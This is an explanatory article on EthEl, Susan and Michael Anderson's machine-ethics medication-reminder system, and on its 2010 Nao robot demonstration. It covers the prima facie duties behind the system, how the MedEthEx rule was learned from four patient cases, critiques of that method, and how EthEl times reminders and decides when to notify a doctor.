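# EthEl, the medication-reminder system, and its 2010 demonstration on a Nao robot

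## The problem of a patient who refuses a reminder

EthEl (short for "ethical elder care") is a prototype program that reminds a patient to take medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built it as an experiment in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave acceptably towards people. In 2010 they programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao with EthEl's ethical principle.

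Suppose a woman in her seventies, of sound mind and living alone, is due to take an antibiotic at noon. The machine reminds her, and she ignores the reminder. The machine can then wait, remind her again, or tell her doctor.

Waiting leaves the choice with the patient, if she has made one. But her infection may get worse in the meantime, and some of the drug's benefit may be lost by evening. A second reminder is hardly an imposition if she was on the telephone at noon and forgot, but if she heard the first one and decided against the tablet, it is nagging, and a fifth is worse. Telling the doctor may be the surest way to get her treated, but it is also the most intrusive, because she then has to account for herself to someone she did not call.

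In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, October 2010), the Andersons treat a robot's reminding a patient too often and its notifying someone too soon as violations of her autonomy. They assume that the patient is a competent adult. This assumption matters because the refusal of a badly confused patient would raise different questions.

How the robot should respond to a refusal depends largely on the drug. GlobalSpec, an engineering trade site, wrote in November 2010 that the robot should back off when a patient turns down a painkiller, but may insist or report the refusal when going without the medicine would put the patient at serious risk. Most medicines fall somewhere between those two cases, and the risk grows as the hours pass.

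When the Andersons began their work, designers of existing reminder systems had concentrated on "context-awareness", which means using information about what a person is doing to choose a good moment for the reminder. Better timing helps a woman who is on the telephone when her medication is due, but not one who has decided not to take it.

### The Andersons and their systems

Susan Anderson taught philosophy at the University of Connecticut and Michael Anderson taught computer science at the University of Hartford. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, they are married and organised the first international conference on machine ethics in 2005. Their project seems to have been close to the care of old people from the start, since a symposium programme on Northeastern University's website lists them presenting an early version of MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser, in a session that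 the machine ethics meeting shared with one on technology for eldercare.

A 2006 paper with Chris Armen described MedEthEx more fully. EthEl appeared in print in 2007. Anderson and Anderson (2008) devoted a paper, *ETHEL*, to the system at a November symposium on artificial intelligence in eldercare in Arlington, Virginia. The Nao demonstration came in 2010. Anderson and Anderson (2011) reviewed the adviser, the reminder program and the robot in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, a paper for a workshop in San Francisco.

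### Duties that can give way

To build any of these systems, the Andersons first needed a moral theory they could implement in a program. The obvious candidate is act utilitarianism, according to which the right action has the best net consequences for everyone affected. Its popular hedonistic version is already nearly an algorithm: for each action, multiply the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total.

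The Andersons accept that a machine could do this, perhaps better than people do, but they reject the theory. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, a 2009 magazine article, they object that the theory can justify sacrificing one person for the greater good and that it has trouble accounting for what people deserve for their past behaviour. Kant's ethics handles rights better, but critics say it ignores consequences. In the noon case, a machine that counted only pleasures would weigh little besides the woman's irritation against the next reminder, and it would leave out her right to refuse.

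They turned instead to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. The central idea of his 1930 book *The Right and the Good* is the prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this the most innovative element of Ross's theory.

Ross proposed seven such duties, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) defines. Fidelity is keeping promises, reparation is making amends for wrongs, and gratitude is repaying those who have done us good. Justice, in Ross's sense, is matching happiness to merit. Beneficence is promoting the good of others, self-improvement is improving one's own character, and non-maleficence is not injuring anyone.

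"Prima facie" means "at first glance", which is a little misleading because a prima facie duty still counts when another duty outweighs it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) suggests reading the seven duties as types of moral reason, which may be the easier way to think of them. For example, a promise is always a reason to do what one promised, even when there is a better reason to do something else.

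Anderson and Anderson give an everyday example of having to decide which reason is better. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clear their gutters today. Then a friend phones to say that her car has broken down and she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to clear the gutters, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to do either. Ross offered no rule for such conflicts, and thought we have to use our intuition about the particular case.

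The Andersons regard this as the main gap in the theory. People may have no intuition about a case, or their intuitions may differ, and they tend to favour whichever duty lets them do what they already wanted to do. A follower of Ross could reply that judgment is all anyone has here, and that any rule meant to replace it would get some cases wrong. That is a reasonable reply for a person to make, but it doesn't help a programmer, who has to give the machine something to compute. The Andersons therefore had a learning program extract a rule from cases on which they believed ethicists agree.

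### Four principles and three duties

Seven duties are a lot to balance, and the Andersons started with four principles for medicine, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had published in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Respect for autonomy means that health workers do not interfere with a patient's effective control over her own care. Nonmaleficence means not harming the patient, and beneficence means promoting her welfare. Justice means distributing health services and burdens fairly.

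Three of these duties come from Ross. The other, respect for autonomy, creates the dilemma when a patient refuses a tablet. If only harm and benefit mattered, the machine might as well keep reminding the patient until they gave in.

The Andersons chose medicine for practical reasons. They thought medical ethicists agreed with one another more than other ethicists did, because they had spent decades on real cases from hospitals and review boards. They also thought that medicine's goal, the best possible health of the patient, needed no defence, whereas the goals of business or law may be open to objection. They concluded that machines should not act on their own where ethicists do not agree on the right answer.

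EthEl uses only three of the four principles. It leaves out justice because the Andersons chose a kind of case that involves one patient and one treatment. Nobody else is waiting for the woman's antibiotic, so there is no question of how to divide it fairly.

The Andersons use nonmaleficence in a slightly broader sense than Ross. Ross's version is a duty not to injure people, and a machine that fails to give a reminder injures nobody. The Andersons also include harm that the machine could have helped to prevent, so letting an infection spread counts against nonmaleficence. Missing out on an improvement counts against beneficence. One skipped drug can count against both duties, but the Andersons keep them separate and cite Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

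Their original case had no machine in it. A doctor recommends a treatment to a competent adult, and the patient says no. Should the doctor accept the answer or try again to change the patient's mind? What troubles the doctor is the reason behind the refusal, and here the Andersons need a definition. A patient's decision is fully autonomous when:

- the patient makes it intentionally;
- the patient understands the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment well enough;
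- the patient is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money;
- the patient is sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that are likely to change over time.

Competence is a trait of the person, but full autonomy, as the Andersons define it, depends on the particular decision. A competent patient may skip her antibiotic because she cannot afford the next packet, or because the last tablet made her too sick to think clearly. Neither refusal is fully autonomous by that definition.

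Anderson and Anderson describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the possible consequences, and the likely complications are not severe. They class his refusal as fully autonomous and say medical ethicists would have the doctor accept it. It presumably matters that the beliefs are long-standing, since a recent conviction might count as a value that is likely to change.

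The words "sufficiently free" leave room for judgment. Almost everyone feels some fear or family pressure when deciding about medicine, and the definition does not specify how much of either is too much.

### From an adviser to a program that acts

MedEthEx, short for "medical ethics expert", deals with the doctor's case. The program asks its user questions about the patient, converts the answers into numbers for the three duties, applies the learned rule and displays a recommendation with a justification. The user then decides what to do, so a doctor who finds the advice absurd can ignore it.

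EthEl applies the same rule to the medication case, with reminding or notifying in place of trying again. The duties are comparable, since in both cases respecting the patient's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm and lost benefit. The parallel is looser in other respects, because a doctor who tries again is still talking to the patient, whereas a notification goes to somebody else.

The larger difference is that EthEl acts on its own decisions. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters facts about the medicine beforehand. EthEl then issues reminders and notifies the overseer without a human reviewing its decisions first. Somebody may still catch bad advice from MedEthEx, but if EthEl makes a mistake, it pesters a patient for no good reason or fails to tell a doctor about a dangerous refusal.

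The Andersons classify programs like this using a scheme for ethical agents that the philosopher James Moor set out in 2006. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* restated it for general readers in 2009. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and computes its action from them. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human being, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

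Two imaginary pill reminders illustrate the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents. The first follows a table stored by its programmer, with an entry to telephone the doctor after two hours for a particular heart drug. The second works out from the facts about the drug how much harm is building up, then uses a general rule to weigh that harm against the intrusion. Both may telephone at exactly the same minute. But when the doctor prescribes a new drug, the first reminder's programmer has to think through the ethics again, while the second reminder needs only the new facts. The second can also cite its rule if someone asks why it called. The Andersons put great weight on this, because they think a machine that gives correct answers but can't cite a principle to justify them lacks something essential to an ethical agent.

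EthEl's designers described it in 2007 as minimally satisfying Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, within a constrained domain. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, published the same year, Moor called an explicit ethical robot "futuristic at the moment". His description of such a robot refers to a variety of situations, whereas EthEl handles only one type. But he also allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree. If so, "minimally" is about right, because EthEl does compute its action from a principle but has only one.

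Moor also points out that a robot might be competent to decide what someone should eat for her next meal, and she might still justifiably wish to decide for herself. This bears on the woman and her antibiotic, because even if the robot is right that she should take it, that does not settle whose decision it is.

### The program, the robot and the imagined robot

The Andersons are partly responsible for some confusion over the name EthEl. They used it for the reminder software in their 2007 and 2008 papers, and in 2009 they expanded it to "Ethical Eldercare System".

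The 2010 demonstration used the same learned rule on a Nao, a toddler-sized robot that could walk to the patient, bring the medicine and e-mail the overseer. The Scientific American article uses the name EthEl for an imagined "full-fledged" elder care robot, rather than for the Nao, and describes its typical day in an assisted-living facility. EthEl makes rounds offering drinks and carrying messages, breaks off to find a nurse for a resident in distress, and brings a man his medication at ten o'clock. It also has a duty to maintain itself, so it returns to a wall socket to recharge when its power runs low. The Andersons say that such a robot would need a more complicated principle than the one they had.

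Others then treated the two robots as one. Franz, a company whose programming tools Michael Anderson used, has a web page titled *EthEl* that describes the Nao work. The page also repeats an anecdote from the Scientific American article, in which a robot settles a quarrel between two residents over the television remote and explains why its decision was fair. It omits the article's next sentence, in which the Andersons say the scenario is "still theoretical".

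## The rule EthEl used and the cases behind it

EthEl's rule came from MedEthEx, which the Andersons had trained on the doctor's dilemma of whether to accept a patient's refusal or try again. None of the training cases were about medication reminders. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, describes both systems as learning the relation "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another, but EthEl reused what MedEthEx had already learned.

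Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, give practical reasons for starting with an adviser. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited set of situations, and the public will probably accept a machine that advises more easily than one that acts. Human users can also supply the facts, and when ethicists disagree about a case, the adviser can leave the decision to its user. Their 2006 conference paper, *MedEthEx*, presents the adviser as a first step towards machines that deal directly with people who need health care. EthEl is such a machine, and it lacks some of the adviser's advantages because it acts on its own decisions.

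### How a refusal becomes numbers

For each of the two actions, the program stores one number per duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). A 0 means the action neither satisfies nor violates the duty.

The Andersons had used a similar scale in Jeremy, an earlier program that implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism. Jeremy's user rated each person's pleasure from −2 to +2 and then rated its likelihood separately, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. In MedEthEx, a single level represents the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people it affects. Likelihood appears only as the word "likely" in the definitions of the levels.

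For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will likely prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will likely lead to severe, preventable harm. For beneficence, +2 means the action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 means the other action would have done so. Levels of +1 and −1 mean smaller effects of the same kind. The two actions therefore have opposite values on these duties, because if the doctor gives up, the patient loses whatever he stood to gain from another attempt.

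For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, because the health worker does not immediately go along with the patient's wishes. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A score of 0 never occurs because this dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy, and −2 never occurs because nobody forces treatment on him.

A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. In one version of the case, he has an irrational fear of medicines. In the other, long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take them.

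| Reason for refusing | Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Irrational fear | Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Religious beliefs | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Religious beliefs | Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The program subtracts one action's levels from the other's and works with the resulting differentials. In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, the differentials for trying again over accepting the refusal are (4, 4, −2) for the frightened man and (4, 4, −3) for the religious man. The cases differ by only one point on autonomy, but that point reverses the answer. The doctor should go back to the frightened man, because his fear is an internal constraint on his decision. But Anderson and colleagues hold that the doctor must accept the religious man's refusal, even though he will probably die, because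 a competent adult should have control over what is done to his body.

The numbers leave out how likely the doctor is to succeed. Trying again gets +2 for preventing a death, as if the patient would take the antibiotic after one more conversation. It gets the same +2 whether the patient is frightened and might well be persuaded, or has held his beliefs for decades and probably would not be.

Setting the numbers also takes a good deal of moral judgment before any learning starts. During training, an ethicist describes the two actions, estimates how far each one satisfies or violates each duty, and names the right action. For example, someone has to decide whether a man's fear is irrational enough to make his refusal less than fully autonomous, and the program receives only the resulting 1 or 2.

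### Four patients

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases. One was the religious man with the fatal infection, and these were the others:

- A patient has a virus that must run its course, and he refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of the symptoms. He has heard false rumours that it is unsafe, so his decision is not fully autonomous, but the doctor should accept it because the medicine would do so little good.
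- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face, and other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor thinks that depression lies behind the refusal and that surgery could vastly improve his life, and should try again.

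The table gives the differentials for each case, with the levels of the wrong action subtracted from those of the right one.

| Patient | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious man with an infection | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Man with a virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Man with cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Man with a facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

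The program also received each case with the actions swapped, as an example of a preference that must not satisfy the rule. Swapping the actions reverses every sign, so the cancer case becomes (−2, −2, 2).

### How the program found its rule

The learning method was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of positive and negative examples. The program started with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. That rule covered all four right answers but also the four swapped cases, so the program added and tightened clauses until the rule covered every training case and none of the swapped ones.

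Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials. One action is preferable to another if its differentials meet all three minimums in at least one clause. A minimum of −4 is no restriction, since no differential can be lower. The final rule has four clauses, one for each training case (the labels are descriptive and not the Andersons' own):

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Training case |
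|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | Religious man |
| Low stakes | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | Man with a virus |
| Harm | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 | Man with cancer |
| Benefit | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | Man with a facial growth |

A reader can recover all of these numbers by hand. The harm clause has to cover the cancer case, (2, 2, −2), and exclude the swapped virus case, (0, 2, −2). Those two differ only in nonmaleficence, so the clause must require at least 1 there, the loosest whole-number minimum that separates them. The clause must also exclude the swapped religious case, (4, 4, −3). That case scores higher than the cancer case on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, so only a minimum on autonomy can exclude it, and −2 is the loosest that works. The training cases don't require a minimum on beneficence, so the clause has none. The other three clauses also use the loosest whole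 numbers that exclude all the swapped cases.

The program needed all four training cases. A single clause requiring an autonomy differential of at least −1 fits both the religious man and the man with the virus, but in this dilemma that amounts to always accepting the refusal. The cancer case rules that out. The facial growth case, (0, 4, −2), falls outside any rule built in this way from the other three, so it needed its own clause, and it also forced the program to tighten the low-stakes clause. The man who refuses an antibiotic out of fear would add nothing as a fifth training case, because the harm clause already covers him.

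Some of the exact thresholds are less well supported than they look. In the doctor's dilemma, the harm differential is always 0, ±2 or ±4, so a minimum of 2 in the harm clause would give the same answers as a minimum of 1. In EthEl, the levels change over time, so the choice between 1 and 2 can affect when the machine acts. The choice of 1 came from the program's bias toward loose bounds, not from an ethicist's judgment about a case.

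The low-stakes clause has a different problem, which is that it can make each of two actions preferable to the other. This happens when the actions have identical levels, because all three differentials are then 0 and the clause is satisfied whichever action comes first. It cannot happen in the doctor's dilemma, where the actions always differ on autonomy, and raising the clause's minimum on autonomy from −1 to 1 would prevent it without changing any answer there. Still, consistency is the first quality that Anderson and colleagues ask of an ethical theory.

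### Why the rule is not a weighted sum

Anderson and colleagues say that a more obvious design, giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, cannot capture the relationships between these duties. Two of their training cases prove this.

Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For the cancer patient, trying again must score higher than accepting, so 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, or *n* + *b* > *a*. For the religious man, accepting must score higher, so 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, or *n* + *b* < ¾*a*. Because *a* is greater than zero, no weights can satisfy both conditions.

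However, the proof depends on the scale. Harm and benefit are twice as large in the religious man's case as in the cancer patient's, while the autonomy differential rises only from 2 to 3. If the Andersons had coded a fully autonomous refusal with a differential of 7, a weighted sum could have matched every answer their rule gives. So the failure of weights reflects the coding as well as the ethics. The Andersons wanted full autonomy to win however much is at stake, and a clause can express that directly.

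### The eighteen possible cases

The dilemma allows two settings for autonomy, three for harm and three for benefit, which makes 18 cases. The table shows the rule's answer in each case and marks the training cases with an asterisk.

| Refusal | Harm at stake | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully autonomous | None | Accept | Accept* | Try again* |
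| Not fully autonomous | Some | Try again | Try again* | Try again |
| Not fully autonomous | Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Fully autonomous | None | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fully autonomous | Some | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fully autonomous | Severe | Accept | Accept | Accept* |

When the refusal is fully autonomous, accepting has an autonomy differential of 2 − (−1) = 3. That satisfies the full-autonomy clause, which has no other condition, so the rule favours accepting in all nine cells. Trying again has a differential of −3, which is too low to satisfy any clause.

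When the refusal is not fully autonomous, trying again has an autonomy differential of −2, which both the harm and benefit clauses allow. The harm clause covers the six cells with some or severe harm at stake. The benefit clause adds the cell with great benefit and no harm, so the doctor should try again in seven cells. In the other two, little or nothing is at stake, and the low-stakes clause favours accepting the refusal.

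Anderson and colleagues put the rule into English: when a refusal is less than fully autonomous, the health worker should contest it if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all, or would violate beneficence severely. This sentence corresponds to the harm and benefit clauses. Doctors presumably recognise the advice, but the Andersons believed nobody had stated the principle explicitly before. They offered it as evidence that machine learning could contribute to ethical theory.

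### Fourteen correct answers

Four of the 18 cases were training cases. In the other 14, the rule gave the answer the Andersons considered correct. Anderson and colleagues take this as support for their whole approach to computing ethics.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, she should also accept one when less is at stake. That settles eight of the 14 cells. If she should accept a poorly informed refusal of a slightly useful medicine, she should accept the same refusal of a useless one, which settles a ninth. If some harm together with some benefit is enough reason to try again, more of either must also be enough, which settles another three.

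The two remaining cells both involve a refusal that is not fully autonomous. One has some harm and no benefit at stake, and the other has severe harm and no benefit. Here the program had to go beyond its training cases, and it did so by restricting as few differentials as possible. A harm clause that also required some lost benefit would have fitted the four training cases just as well, but it would have given no answer in either cell.

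If higher stakes never weaken the case for trying again, there are only three ways to complete the table. The doctor tries again in both of these cells, in neither, or only where the harm is severe. The test showed that the program's answer was the right one.

A doctor who used a cruder rule based only on autonomy, accepting every fully autonomous refusal and challenging all the others, would get 13 of the 14 test cases right. Her only mistake would be to press a patient to accept a treatment that neither prevents harm nor brings any benefit, and it is hard to see why anyone would have recommended that treatment.

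The two remaining cells matter more for Anderson and colleagues' claim that the rule supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The table does contain such an asymmetry. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm alone is a reason to try again, but some lost benefit alone is not.

The training cases did not require the rule to treat harm and benefit differently. A rule that treats them alike also gets all four cases right. It counts some harm or some benefit as one point and severe harm or great benefit as two, and the doctor challenges a refusal that is not fully autonomous when the total reaches two. It differs from the learned rule only when there is some harm and no benefit. The support for Ross therefore rests on that combination, and the reason for thinking that the program got it right is that the ethicists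 gave the same answer.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program goes beyond its evidence. They call the space a clause covers "somewhat speculative" and say that the program's answers there can be assumed correct until a counterexample turns up. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of moving back and forth between principles and particular cases and revising the principles when the cases require it. This policy is sensible for an adviser whose user can object to a bad answer, but when the machine acts by itself, an error may come to light only after it has affected a patient.

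### Where the correct answers came from

The answers came from the project's ethicist and from a discussion of similar cases in *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making decisions for patients who cannot make their own. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the ethicist's views reflect a general consensus. The Andersons later said they had assumed that bioethicists agreed on these answers.

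The same judgments thus supplied both the training answers and the test answers. That is fine for testing whether a short rule can reproduce a set of judgments, and the test shows that it can. But it doesn't show whether other ethicists would fill in the table the same way. The Andersons also had no standard procedure to follow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reported that technologists still had no consensus on how best to validate such systems.

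The Andersons' table assumes that the patient is competent and treats autonomy and harm as separate inputs. Its answers come from Buchanan and Brock, who are best known for the view that the standard for competence should rise with the risk of the patient's choice. On their view, a patient who refuses a life-saving drug has to show better understanding and reasoning than one who refuses a minor drug. A doctor who agreed with them would have to apply this sliding scale before using the table, and the religious man might then face hard questions about his competence because he could die. Beauchamp and Childress, whose principles gave the system its duties, later criticised the sliding scale, so the sources of the system's duties and answers disagree about when a patient is competent to refuse.

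There is also disagreement about the nine cells in which the doctor always accepts. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, an article on treatment refusals, defends "very limited but important exceptions" to the principle that nobody should overrule a competent adult's refusal. It maintains that almost all doctors, lawyers and judges would agree on when to make these exceptions, although they are reluctant to challenge the principle openly. This conflicts with the Andersons' view less than it seems to, because the exceptions concern seriously irrational refusals, many of which the Andersons would class as less than fully autonomous, and because trying again is much milder than overruling a patient. But if it is ever right to overrule a refusal that the Andersons would class as fully autonomous, it is presumably right to have one more conversation first, and the table never allows that for such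 refusals.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant features of a situation changed people's moral intuitions, and they doubt that professional ethicists do much better. They acknowledge that their evidence about professionals is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system trained on agreement has nothing to go on where ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should not make decisions in such cases, but this does not help once a machine is already in one, because a reminder system that does nothing has in effect let the refusal stand.

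More recent work has questioned whether each case needs one right answer. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of language models on medical ethics, includes a case in which discharging a patient and restraining him are both clinically valid options. Answers earn credit for identifying the conflict between autonomy and the other principles and for comparing the alternatives. The Andersons' method needs a preferred action in every training case, so they could not have included a case like that among their four.

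Using the rule in EthEl also required assuming that the answers to the 18 cases would carry over to a different dilemma. None of those cases involves a reminder the patient has ignored, or a message to a doctor about a patient who may not want the doctor to know.

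## How EthEl timed reminders and notifications

To use the MedEthEx rule in EthEl, the Andersons had to make the duty levels change with time. A doctor whose patient refuses treatment makes one decision, with the possible harm and benefit already known, but a missed tablet usually matters very little after ten minutes and may matter a lot after a whole day. They published their method in *Ethical Healthcare Agents*, a chapter in Sordo, Vaidya and Jain's *Advanced Computational Intelligence Paradigms in Healthcare* (2008).

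### What the overseer enters

Before EthEl can do anything, the overseer enters five facts:

- the time at which the patient should take the medicine;
- the maximum harm that could occur if she does not take it (none, some or considerable);
- the number of hours it would take for that harm to occur;
- the maximum good she could expect from taking it;
- the number of hours it would take for that benefit to be lost.

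EthEl counts "none" as 0, "some" as 1 and "considerable" as 2. The Scientific American article lists the same five inputs for the Nao robot, all of which describe the medicine rather than the patient.

EthEl, not the overseer, sets the number of reminders. It adds 2 to the harm figure or, if no harm is at stake, 1 to the benefit figure, which gives two to four reminders. The Andersons call this formula "a reasonable first pass". They wanted frequent reminders when the patient could come to serious harm, partly so that EthEl would not have to notify anyone. They wanted as few reminders as possible when too little was at stake to justify notifying the overseer.

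### How the duty levels change

The harm rate is the maximum harm divided by the hours it takes to occur, and the benefit rate is the maximum benefit divided by the hours it takes to disappear. If missing a dose could do considerable harm (level 2) within eight hours, the harm rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25 levels per hour.

The autonomy rate equals the harm rate if the maximum harm is greater than the maximum benefit. Otherwise, it is the average of the harm and benefit rates. The Andersons argue that as the harm mounts, there is more reason to suspect that the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous.

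EthEl makes two comparisons, between reminding and not reminding and between notifying the overseer and accepting the refusal. The four actions start from these levels at the time of the dose:

| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | 0, rising | 0, rising | −1, constant |
| Do not remind | 0, falling | 0, falling | +2, falling |
| Notify | 0, rising | 0, rising | −2, rising |
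| Accept | 0, falling | 0, falling | +2, falling |

A level for harm or benefit changes only if the medicine has that kind of effect. Notifying the doctor starts at −2 on autonomy because the Andersons consider an immediate message a serious violation. They consider a reminder a minor violation, however many the patient has already had, so a fourth reminder scores −1, the same as the first. Only the gaps between reminders protect the patient from nagging.

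EthEl gives the first reminder when the dose is due because the overseer ordered it, without applying the rule. Under the rule, EthEl would stay silent at that moment, since the patient has not yet lost anything and silence fully respects her autonomy.

If the patient refuses her medication, EthEl compares notifying the overseer with accepting the refusal. If notifying is preferable, it contacts the overseer. Otherwise, it checks every five minutes whether to remind her again. For this second comparison, it multiplies the rates at which the levels change by the number of reminders, so that reminders come due before a notification does.

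The Andersons do not say when each count starts. Their examples work if the notification levels run continuously from the time of the dose and the reminder levels reset to their starting values after every reminder. Without that reset, once reminding became preferable it would stay preferable, and EthEl would repeat the reminder at every five-minute check.

### An afternoon with EthEl

Suppose the doctor of the woman with the noon antibiotic enters considerable harm and some benefit, with eight hours for each. The harm rate is 0.25 per hour and the benefit rate is 0.125. The maximum harm is greater than the maximum benefit, so the autonomy rate is also 0.25.

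She refuses the tablet at noon. The number of reminders is 2 + 2 = 4, so EthEl multiplies the rates by four when it compares reminding with not reminding. At one o'clock, the levels for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are (1, 0.5, −1) for reminding and (−1, −0.5, 1) for not reminding, so the differentials are (2, 1, −2). This satisfies the rule's harm clause, which requires at least 1 on nonmaleficence and at least −2 on autonomy, so EthEl reminds her again. At the previous check, five minutes earlier, the autonomy differential was still slightly below −2. If she keeps refusing, EthEl reminds her again at two and three o'clock.

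Meanwhile, the notification levels have been moving at the ordinary rates. The table gives the differentials for notifying over accepting.

| Time | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 0 | −4 | Accept |
| 1:00 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −3.5 | Accept |
| 2:00 | +1 | +0.5 | −3 | Accept |
| 3:00 | +1.5 | +0.75 | −2.5 | Neither |
| 4:00 | +2 | +1 | −2 | Notify |

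Enough harm has built up by two o'clock to satisfy the harm clause, but the autonomy differential does not reach −2 until four, when EthEl contacts the doctor. A fifth reminder would also be due then, but EthEl checks whether to notify before it checks whether to remind. By the doctor's estimate, half the harm has occurred at that point and four hours remain to prevent the rest.

### The Andersons' cases

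The Andersons describe four cases in which the dose is due at noon, the patient refuses every time, and both the harm and the loss of benefit take six hours. The formula gives exact times for these cases and for the other possible combinations:

| Harm | Benefit | Reminders | Overseer notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable | Any | 12:00, 12:45, 1:30, 2:15 | 3:00 |
| Some | Considerable | 12:00, 1:20, 2:40 | 4:00 |
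| Some | Some or none | 12:00, 2:00, 4:00 | 6:00 |
| None | Considerable | 12:00, 2:00, 4:00 | 6:00 |
| None | Some | 12:00, 6:00 | Never |

These times agree with the Andersons' account. When considerable harm and benefit are at stake, EthEl reminds the patient often and notifies the overseer well before the six hours are up. With some harm and considerable benefit, it gives fewer reminders and notifies the overseer later, but still before the maximum. With some harm and some benefit, it spaces the reminders further apart and notifies the overseer only when the maximum is reached. With only some benefit at stake, it never notifies the overseer of the refusal.

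The levels must stop changing after six hours for EthEl never to contact the doctor about a small benefit. If they kept changing at the same rates, EthEl would contact the doctor at midnight about a benefit that had disappeared at six in the evening. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical critique of the Andersons' approach, describes the process as ending once the harm or loss of benefit is complete, which avoids this problem.

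EthEl must have applied its rule to unrounded levels, because only those fit all four cases. If it had first rounded every level to the nearest whole number, it would have notified the overseer at about half past one in the case with considerable harm and benefit, and at about three in the case with some of each. The second time is three hours too early to fit the Andersons' account. If it had counted only completed levels, it would have waited until six in the case with some harm and considerable benefit, but the Andersons say the notification comes before the maximum.

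*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* gives a different account of how EthEl decides. In its example, a patient called Edith gets her first reminder an hour after the dose is due, then one every five minutes for two hours. In fact, EthEl checks every five minutes but never gives more than four reminders. In the paper's account, EthEl also adds up each action's three levels and chooses the action with the higher total. The Andersons had rejected weighted sums, and in the case with some harm and some benefit, adding the levels would move the notification from six o'clock to just after four.

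### When the rule prefers neither action, or both

At three o'clock in the antibiotic example, the rule ranks neither notifying nor accepting above the other. Too much harm has built up for accepting to satisfy the low-stakes clause, and the autonomy differential is no longer large enough for the full-autonomy clause. But notifying is still too great an intrusion to satisfy the harm clause. This gap lasts from just after two until four, which is half the time before EthEl notifies the doctor.

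The doctor's dilemma has no such gap, because the rule gives an answer in all 18 of its cases. EthEl has the gap because its levels pass through values that never occur in the dilemma. For example, an autonomy differential of 2.5 in favour of accepting lies between the two values the rule had dealt with before.

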